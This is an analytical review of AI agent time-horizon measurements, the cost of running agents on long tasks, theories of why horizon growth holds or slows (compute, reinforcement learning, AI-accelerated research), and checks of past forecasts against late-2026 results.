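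The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use data it can't open. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks at every length were impossible. Agents would then have succeeded at 54% of the feasible tasks in the shorter band and 41% in the longer one, and their 80% horizon on feasible tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve Naam's ratio. The share of impossible tasks would have to be implausibly large to remove the gap, since agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of work.

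METR and OpenAI may also be estimating times for different kinds of workers. METR's times come from outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers did on repairs to METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, 12 minutes inside OpenAI could equal one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to somewhere between 2 and 7. It isn't clear which kind of worker the classifier's estimates assume, but this difference could explain more of the gap than any of the three objections.

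The shape of METR's scale also exaggerates the gap a little. Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true for OpenAI's tasks, there is almost no difference in ability between 12 and 30 minutes, and the gap left to explain is the factor of 13 from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours.

Even so, some of the gap is probably real. Kinniment and colleagues say that results on METR's own more expensive tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures, as one would expect if the usual test tasks are too clean. Maintainers also reject some working code, which suggests that test scores overstate how much usable work an agent produces.

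### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that time horizons on real work differ from those on benchmarks in growth rate as well as length. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The March and October figures appear to support his argument. The implied 80% horizon rose by less than a third in those seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it should have nearly quadrupled.

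At 50% success, the horizon in the same data grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, just outside the slow end of METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve of success against task length also became flatter, so the point where it crosses 80% hardly moved. A flatter curve means that failure depends less on task length. The remaining failures may come from missing context, misunderstood instructions or poor judgment, which can spoil a ten-minute task as easily as a five-hour one.

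Impossible tasks would produce the same pattern. If 15% of tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the feasible ones would have risen from 17 minutes to 34, doubling about every seven months instead of every 19. A modest assumption about a share that nobody has measured changes the doubling time by a factor of more than two. Changes in what researchers delegate could also bias the estimate in either direction. Naam's claim of much slower growth may be right for people who need reliable agents, but seven months of data aren't enough to establish it.

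The dispute is about both the level and the slope of the trend, and the evidence is much stronger for a lower level than for a flatter slope. Reviewers' verdicts and the companies' internal records all show agents doing worse at work than in METR's automatic tests. The evidence on the slope is mixed. Horizons on METR's more expensive tasks were shorter but doubled at a similar rate, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose faster than METR's trend would suggest. Only the internal figures at 80% success point to a marked slowdown, and those figures are the part of OpenAI's curve most sensitive to broken tasks and classification errors.

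## What the best agents cost to run on long tasks

Success rates don't measure the cost of each attempt. METR's horizons don't either, because METR gives agents enough tokens that more would hardly improve their results. When horizons lengthen, agents may be doing more with the same compute, or they may be using far more compute on each task. If they are using far more, the best agents could become able to complete tasks so long that hardly anyone could afford to run them.

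### Ord's cost per human hour

Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates what agents cost per hour of human work by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon by the time a person would need. An agent that spends $26 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $13 an hour, however quickly it finishes. If horizons and the cost of an attempt both triple each year, agents stay equally expensive relative to people. If the cost grows faster than horizons, agents become less competitive even as they complete longer tasks. Ord thought faster cost growth was plausible because, over the seven years of METR's trend, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and produced about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency had also improved greatly.

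METR's total spending on each model doesn't reliably show what the model's best result costs, since METR sometimes spent just enough to get that result and sometimes many times more. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results that plots an agent's horizon against the spending limit for each task, on logarithmic axes. Runs that hadn't finished within the limit counted as failures. The line for people is almost straight, because eight hours of work costs about eight times as much as one. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

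If *H*(*c*) is the horizon at a spending limit of *c*, the hourly cost is *c*/*H*(*c*). Ord calls the point where this cost is lowest the sweet spot. At that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%, and beyond it, spending grows faster than the horizon. The plateau begins roughly at what he calls the saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

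| Worker | Task length or point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Any length | $120 at best |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. It also fails half the time on the two-hour task, so a user pays for two attempts per success on average, or $480 for work that an engineer would do for $240.

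Models with longer horizons generally had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending partly drives METR's trend. But the correlation depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR estimated from those of OpenAI's older o1. Ord warned that both models might be several times cheaper. He also plotted costs against horizons instead of release dates, so his figures don't give a yearly growth rate.

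### Spending limits and actual spending

A more serious problem is that the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon can be much higher than the cost of a typical task of that length, because METR's fitted curve also depends on the agent's successes at longer tasks. Suppose an agent usually spends $2 on a two-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour one. With a $2 limit, its eight-hour successes become failures, which lowers the whole curve. The agent may need a $40 limit to show a two-hour horizon. Ord's method would then give $20 an hour, although the agent usually spends $1 an hour on two-hour tasks.

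Token counts in METR's public data suggest that successful runs cost much less than the spending limit Ord's method requires. At market prices, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the leading models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that share hasn't risen as horizons have lengthened.

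The 3% figure is probably too low for a real customer, because agents tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length and customers also pay for failures. But even if a failure cost ten times as much as a success, an agent that succeeded half the time would cost about 33% of the human price per success, plus the cost of checking its work. Ord's hourly figures therefore better describe the spending limit needed to reach the full horizon than the usual cost of the work. His evidence that the usual cost is rising relative to wages is weak.

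### Denain's reply

Ord's essay belongs to a series, introduced in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, about AI improvements needing exponentially more compute. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers get its benefits only by paying for more inference. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every task.

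Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use compute. On a chart OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

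In February 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI. He agreed that newly possible tasks often need long outputs and can be expensive at first, but he didn't think they would stay expensive. Ord had compared models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis couldn't show how quickly later models reach the same ability for less. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten the models' reasoning and run them more efficiently on better chips. Denain estimated that, overall, the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

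He also thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and training methods had probably improved since. In one smaller-scale comparison, a newer reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to about 100-fold, the same as for inference.

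Denain's main point is convincing for tasks that agents can already do, although his rate comes mostly from tests with short answers. His argument doesn't show what a task will cost when agents can first do it.

### A $5,000 task over two years

AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $5,000, which can serve as an estimate of the cost of a 40-hour task when an agent first succeeds at it. An engineer at Ord's rate of $120 an hour would charge $4,800 for the same task. Suppose the price of a fixed ability then falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and horizons double every four months, or grow eightfold a year.

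| | At first success | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 40-hour task | $5,000 | $500 to $1,000 | $50 to $200 |
| Longest task at the new horizon | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Its cost if compute grows in proportion to length | $5,000 | $4,000 to $8,000 | $3,200 to $12,800 |
| Its cost if the price per human hour stays fixed | $5,000 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
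| An engineer's charge for it | $4,800 | $38,400 | $307,200 |

The original task becomes very cheap, whatever the longest new tasks cost. The 2,560-hour task, about 15 months of work, could cost anywhere from $3,200 to $320,000. The lower figures assume that efficiency gains on old tasks carry over fully to new ones and that a task 64 times longer needs 64 times the compute. AISI's fitted relationship between tokens and human time supports roughly proportional growth, or slower, but its round numbers of millions of tokens for an hour and billions for a week imply much faster growth. If the compute needed rose as task length to the power 1.4, the new task would cost about $17,000 to $68,000, still far less than an engineer.

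If Ord is right and the price per human hour at the frontier doubles every year, the new task would cost $1.28 million after two years, about four times the engineer's charge. At Denain's rates, its cost would fall to the engineer's level 7 to 10 months later. The longest affordable task would then double in length every 5.2 to 5.7 months instead of every four. In general, if each year hourly costs at the frontier rise by a factor of *g* and the price of an existing ability falls by a factor of *F*, the doubling time for the longest affordable task is multiplied by 1 + ln *g*/ln *F*.

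So the two arguments are compatible. Rising frontier costs can make the wait for affordable long tasks longer and longer, even if each individual task becomes cheap fairly soon after agents first manage it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-holding models rose 3- to 18-fold per year, but this doesn't give a value for *g*, because those models were tested on fixed sets of questions rather than on ever longer tasks.

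### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, up from about $14 in late March. The top tenth were each using more than $7,000 a day. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) estimated the recent growth rate from OpenAI's data. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers' use had reached as much as $23,000 a day.

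The August figures imply an average of at least $940 per researcher per day, because a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more and another four tenths used at least $600. An engineer would charge a similar amount, $960, for eight hours at Ord's rate, though OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more. The research organization ran agents for 24.8 hours per human workday, so each agent hour cost at least about $38 at customer prices, but an agent may do several hours' worth of human work in that time.

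Researchers were giving agents more work and often running several at once, so the growth in spending doesn't show that individual tasks became more expensive. OpenAI's own costs are also probably lower than the prices it charges customers. Still, OpenAI has unusually good information about agents, and it found them worth an amount of spending comparable to wages, even though its agents still finished fewer than half of two- to four-hour tasks without help.

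### When experiments cost more than tokens

For AI research, tokens may be a minor part of the cost. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people below that budget and worse above it, because they make quick early gains and then run out of improvements they can find.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Two experienced contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents and estimated their expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their horizons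 of a few thousand dollars were small compared with all the human work put into the contest.

In most runs, experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. If tokens made up the rest, a tenfold fall in their price would have cut the total by only 9% to 27%. METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of computing, since the agents had constant access to four machines full of high-end chips and ran many experiments. But it doubts a more efficient set-up would have changed the expenditure horizons much, because the agents' progress had levelled off. Denain's rate of decline may therefore be too optimistic for research that depends on expensive experiments.

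### Horizons with a fixed budget

Measuring horizons at a fixed budget helps separate improvements in agents from increases in spending. AISI publishes a cyber horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without a limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. With the limit, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, so growth that fast didn't require a bigger token allowance. This is the best published evidence that longer horizons come largely from gains in efficiency.

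They are also partly a result of higher spending, since AISI's trend is steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. For frontier models, raising the token limit 20-fold made the horizon only seven times as long, so the maximum spending per human hour nearly tripled. In Ord's terms, the models were past the sweet spot but well short of saturation, since 10% more spending still lengthened the horizon by about 6.5%. Extra tokens don't help on every task, however. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token limit.

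Limiting tokens doesn't cap spending, because a newer model may cost more per token. A limit set as a share of the human cost avoids this problem and gives longer tasks a larger budget. In METR's public data, the doubling time for models since 2024 stays at 3.0 to 3.3 months under limits from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost. The lowest limit is $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate for an engineer. METR has published curves of horizon against dollars for GPT-5 and against tokens for GPT-5.1 Codex, but it doesn't set a common dollar budget in its main series.

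## Theories of why the trends hold and what could end them

Falling prices and bigger budgets let agents work for longer, but they don't explain why success falls with task length the way it does, or why horizons keep doubling instead of gaining a fixed number of hours each year. Two simple models of how a single agent fails offer possible explanations. Other theories concern the inputs to AI development, mainly compute, reinforcement learning and AI help with research. These theories matter more for forecasts, because a trend that depends on an input should slow when growth in that input slows.

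### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon *h* acts as a half-life for a task of length *t*:

success probability = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

In the model Ord considered, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The model has one adjustable parameter, compared with two for METR's curve. Ord thought it fitted the data about as well, but he didn't run a formal comparison.

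With only one number to adjust, the model makes a firm prediction about reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's first task set was 137 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The miss is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and the half-life model implies about three. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the two curves compare like this:

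| Human time for the task | Half-life model | METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 98% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 12% |

Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply, and less often on long ones. One explanation is that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord himself had adopted this explanation by 2026, but shows that success curves can't establish it because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. The risk is constant within every task, but the combined 50% horizon is three hours and the 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is within the range METR found.

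Repeated runs provide better evidence of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, the task length at which an agent succeeds in all four of four runs should be a quarter of the length at which it succeeds in a single run, because four runs contain four times as much work to fail at. In METR's data it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, according to a 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. In Zhao's model, a factor this small means the risk rises during a task, because a modest cut in length then offsets the extra runs.

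But this inference holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open models on an artificial task. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. So nobody yet knows how the risk of failure changes within a real task. To find out, testers would have to score agents at fixed points during the task. If the risk clearly rose or fell between those points, that would refute the half-life model.

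The constant-risk model also fits human testers poorly. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so a constant risk would put their success rate on 12-hour tasks below 1%, but Ord noticed that they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. The higher success rate may also reflect a mixture of strong and weak testers, which would flatten the curve just as a mixture of tasks does.

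If the half-life model explains the trend, developers keep halving the risk of failure per minute, which doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. In METR's tests, the 50% and 80% horizons have indeed grown at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's internal records fit less well, because the 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October 2026 while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The model also gives a rough estimate of the wait for dependable agents. A 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or six doublings behind it, which is three and a half years at seven months per doubling and a little under two years at 3.6 months. Given how the 80% predictions turned out, the real wait is probably longer.

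### Errors per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same idea but counted steps instead of minutes. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this to one half gives

steps completed at 50% success = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If errors are independent, an agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing about 693. When errors are rare, this number of steps is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so how fast the horizon grows depends on how the error rate falls. The table compares an agent whose error rate halves each year with one whose accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points each year.

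| Year | Accuracy, error rate halving | Steps | Accuracy, rising 0.2 points a year | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 69 | 99% | 69 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 138 | 99.2% | 86 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 277 | 99.4% | 115 |
| 3 | 99.875% | 554 | 99.6% | 173 |
| 4 | 99.94% | 1,109 | 99.8% | 346 |

The first agent's horizon doubles every year even though its accuracy improves by less and less, so someone who saw only its scores on short questions might think progress was ending. The second agent's horizon grows more slowly at first, but by a larger factor each year, and would have no limit in year five. Steady gains in accuracy can therefore produce exponential growth or something faster, depending on what "steady" means.

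The formula assumes that a model's accuracy per step stays constant during a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it doesn't. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. If its accuracy per step were constant, it would be about 95%, much lower than its accuracy on the first step.

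Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and the rest from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Reasoning models may have lengthened horizons by removing a source of failure that making models bigger did not remove.

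Self-correction affects the horizon even more. An agent that notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes leaves only a tenth of them uncorrected, so its horizon is about ten times longer at the same accuracy per step. Repairing 99% would make the horizon about ten times longer again. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often, while an older GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Better recovery could account for a good deal of the growth in horizons, but researchers can't separate its effect from that of better accuracy per step using only the success rate for whole tasks.

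The step-accuracy model would be wrong if horizons kept doubling while agents made just as many uncorrected errors per step. Like the half-life model, it predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and this prediction fails for GPT-5. Both models are more useful for explaining why small improvements have large effects than for predicting how long the improvements will continue.

### Growth in compute

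Compute is an obvious candidate for the cause of those improvements, because it grew exponentially over the same years as horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this observation into a model. In it, the horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the factor by which better methods multiply its value. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute:

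d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments yield more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as methods improve. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*, so algorithmic progress is a result of compute growth and not an independent cause. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and the horizon is some fixed power of *A* × *C*, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

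Whitfill and colleagues tested whether time horizons grow as a fixed power of compute, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. Most of their horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for the models' uneven mix of size and training text. The line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

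They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is greater at 80% because more of the growth happens after the slowdown. The dates start from the seven-month doubling time, so they now look late, but the proportional rule could still hold at a faster pace. Under that rule, if horizons double every 3.6 months while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a drop in compute growth to twofold a year would lengthen the doubling time to a little over seven months.

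The rule can be tested against speedups as well as slowdowns, because horizon growth should accelerate only when compute growth does. Horizons have grown much faster since 2024, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Unless compute for experiments grew unusually fast, this counts against the simplest version of the theory. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out research labour because they assume that compute is the bottleneck, so their model rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more hardware.

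### Chips, power, money and data

How long compute can keep growing depends partly on money. For training compute to grow 4.1-fold a year while the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, spending has to rise about 2.9-fold a year, or 24-fold in three years. So far, revenue has grown faster than that. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But revenue also has to pay for running the models, and no industry of this size could sustain eightfold annual growth for three years, which would be a 500-fold increase. Money is therefore more likely to become a limit in a few years than it was in 2026, though it could become one sooner if investors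 cut funding.

Chips and electricity are harder to expand quickly. New chips do more work per watt, but not four times more each year, so power use has to rise along with compute. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a shortage would last for years even if money were plentiful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't check this finding, because Anthropic had METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks removed.

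The supply of text is also a limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow as the square root of compute, so 4.1-fold annual growth in compute requires about twice as much text each year. The amount people write doesn't grow that fast. Developers can reuse text, generate it with models, or shift compute to reinforcement learning, where good practice tasks are scarce.

Spending on agents that help with research may reach its limit sooner than spending on training. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) noted that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers doubled their token use between 10 July and 15 August. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, dprkay thinks the company can afford only a few more doublings. Cheaper tokens would postpone the limit, though perhaps by only a few months at that pace.

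If any of these limits took effect, compute growth should slow first and horizon growth later. If horizons kept doubling every few months long after compute growth had slowed, that would show that hardware mattered less than the theory implies.

### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

Developers can also speed up progress for a while by moving compute to a neglected stage of training. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth since 2024 to this and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The argument depends on how small reinforcement learning was at the start. Say a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning:

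| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 101 | |
| 10 units | 110 | 9% |
| 100 units | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 units | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds almost nothing to the total training budget, and the second is affordable. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Task horizons would not shrink, but their growth would return to roughly the old rate. dprkay believes that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already so high that it may be impossible to double again.

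The theory fits the speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The timing fits less well, because Greenblatt had seen no very large jump by August 2025 and the predicted slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

Fast progress on work that no program can score would be evidence against the theory. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is the best example so far. Stronger evidence would be a doubling time that stayed near 3.6 months through 2027 while reinforcement learning's share of compute, which only the companies know, stayed flat.

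### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI makes its own developers more productive, progress could speed up even if compute budgets stay the same. The best outside evidence for this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

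METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

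METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the factor of 1.9 is taken at face value, Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR based the 80% largely on evidence it can't publish. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and important intermediate measurements, saying they could help competitors. METR's access gives its judgment considerable weight, but outsiders can't test the attribution, which is the part of the report that matters most for the feedback theory.

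Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Overall progress comes from growth in compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Research also needs labour and experiments. If these are equally important and compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling the pace of research takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

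Those reports deserve some suspicion because developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed. Other evidence doesn't settle the size of the productivity gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. This was his personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

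A twofold gain from AI would not be enough to explain the acceleration. By Cotra's reasoning, it would make research on methods 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected for 2026. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, AI must be helping researchers far more than Kwa's minimum. If careful trials at Anthropic found a gain of two or three times, that would be strong evidence against the 80% figure. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so most of any gain must come from people working with AI.

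Whether the feedback grows or fades depends on λ and β, as in the compute model. If research labour replaces experiments in that equation, and AI supplies labour in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but if λ is smaller, ideas become harder to find faster than AI can make up for it. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the feedback in either case. Cotra considers rapid compounding plausible and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, but one year of faster progress is not enough to estimate λ and β and so test that assumption.

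The question already matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra reads the assessment as showing that the company has crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

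### One larger model family instead

Much of Anthropic's acceleration could come from the introduction of the Mythos family, which is larger than the Opus models that had been the company's biggest. A larger model raises scores once, and a straight line through the points before and after that jump will look steep even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

Mowshowitz thinks that this explanation fits Anthropic's public models but fails when METR's data on unreleased ones are included, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay tried combining a jump with a steeper line after it, which fits the scores well with a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. The larger family would therefore explain part of the factor of 1.9, but not most of the speed-up. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

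In a November 2026 comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's may just be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later.

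This explains why growth in the industry's best score has sped up only once. It also agrees with METR's finding that the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR also suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss is a useful check because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. If nostalgebraist is right that the scores sped up only because of reinforcement learning, loss should not have fallen faster at the same time. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which is mild evidence against that view. But larger models also have lower loss, so the faster fall could come from the jump in model size with Mythos, from faster research,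 or from both. OpenAI's loss fell much more sharply, but the cause is just as unclear, because the backlog of delayed training runs that gw proposes as an explanation could have produced the drop without AI speeding up research.

Anthropic's next few models should be more informative. If they come from the same family and their scores return to the pre-2025 rate of growth, a one-time jump was the main cause of the steeper trend. If scores stay on the steeper trend with ordinary growth in compute, the jump will look like a minor cause. A second break in OpenAI's trend, well after its gains from reasoning models, would be strong evidence for the feedback theory.

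### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's competitors have not stopped and its own smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the run can begin with better methods.

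A shared limit could have a larger effect. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and that each company cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits. A company could respect a limit on loss alone and still lengthen its agents' horizons through reinforcement learning.

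An agreed pause, a shortage of chips and a shortage of ideas would look much the same on a chart of public models. Small training experiments could help distinguish them. If methods kept improving at small scale while the largest models stopped improving, companies would be either holding back or short of hardware, and whether they had spare computing capacity would show which. If progress in the small experiments stalled as well, a shortage of ideas would be the more likely cause.

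## Past forecasts checked against results

It is too early to test most theories of what drives the trends, but several forecasters published numbers with dates attached before the results came in. This section compares their forecasts with two results from November 2026. Faisal reports a 50% horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, and METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and comes from METR's newest tasks, while most of the forecasters had older tasks in mind, so a forecast within a factor of two of it is not a clear miss.

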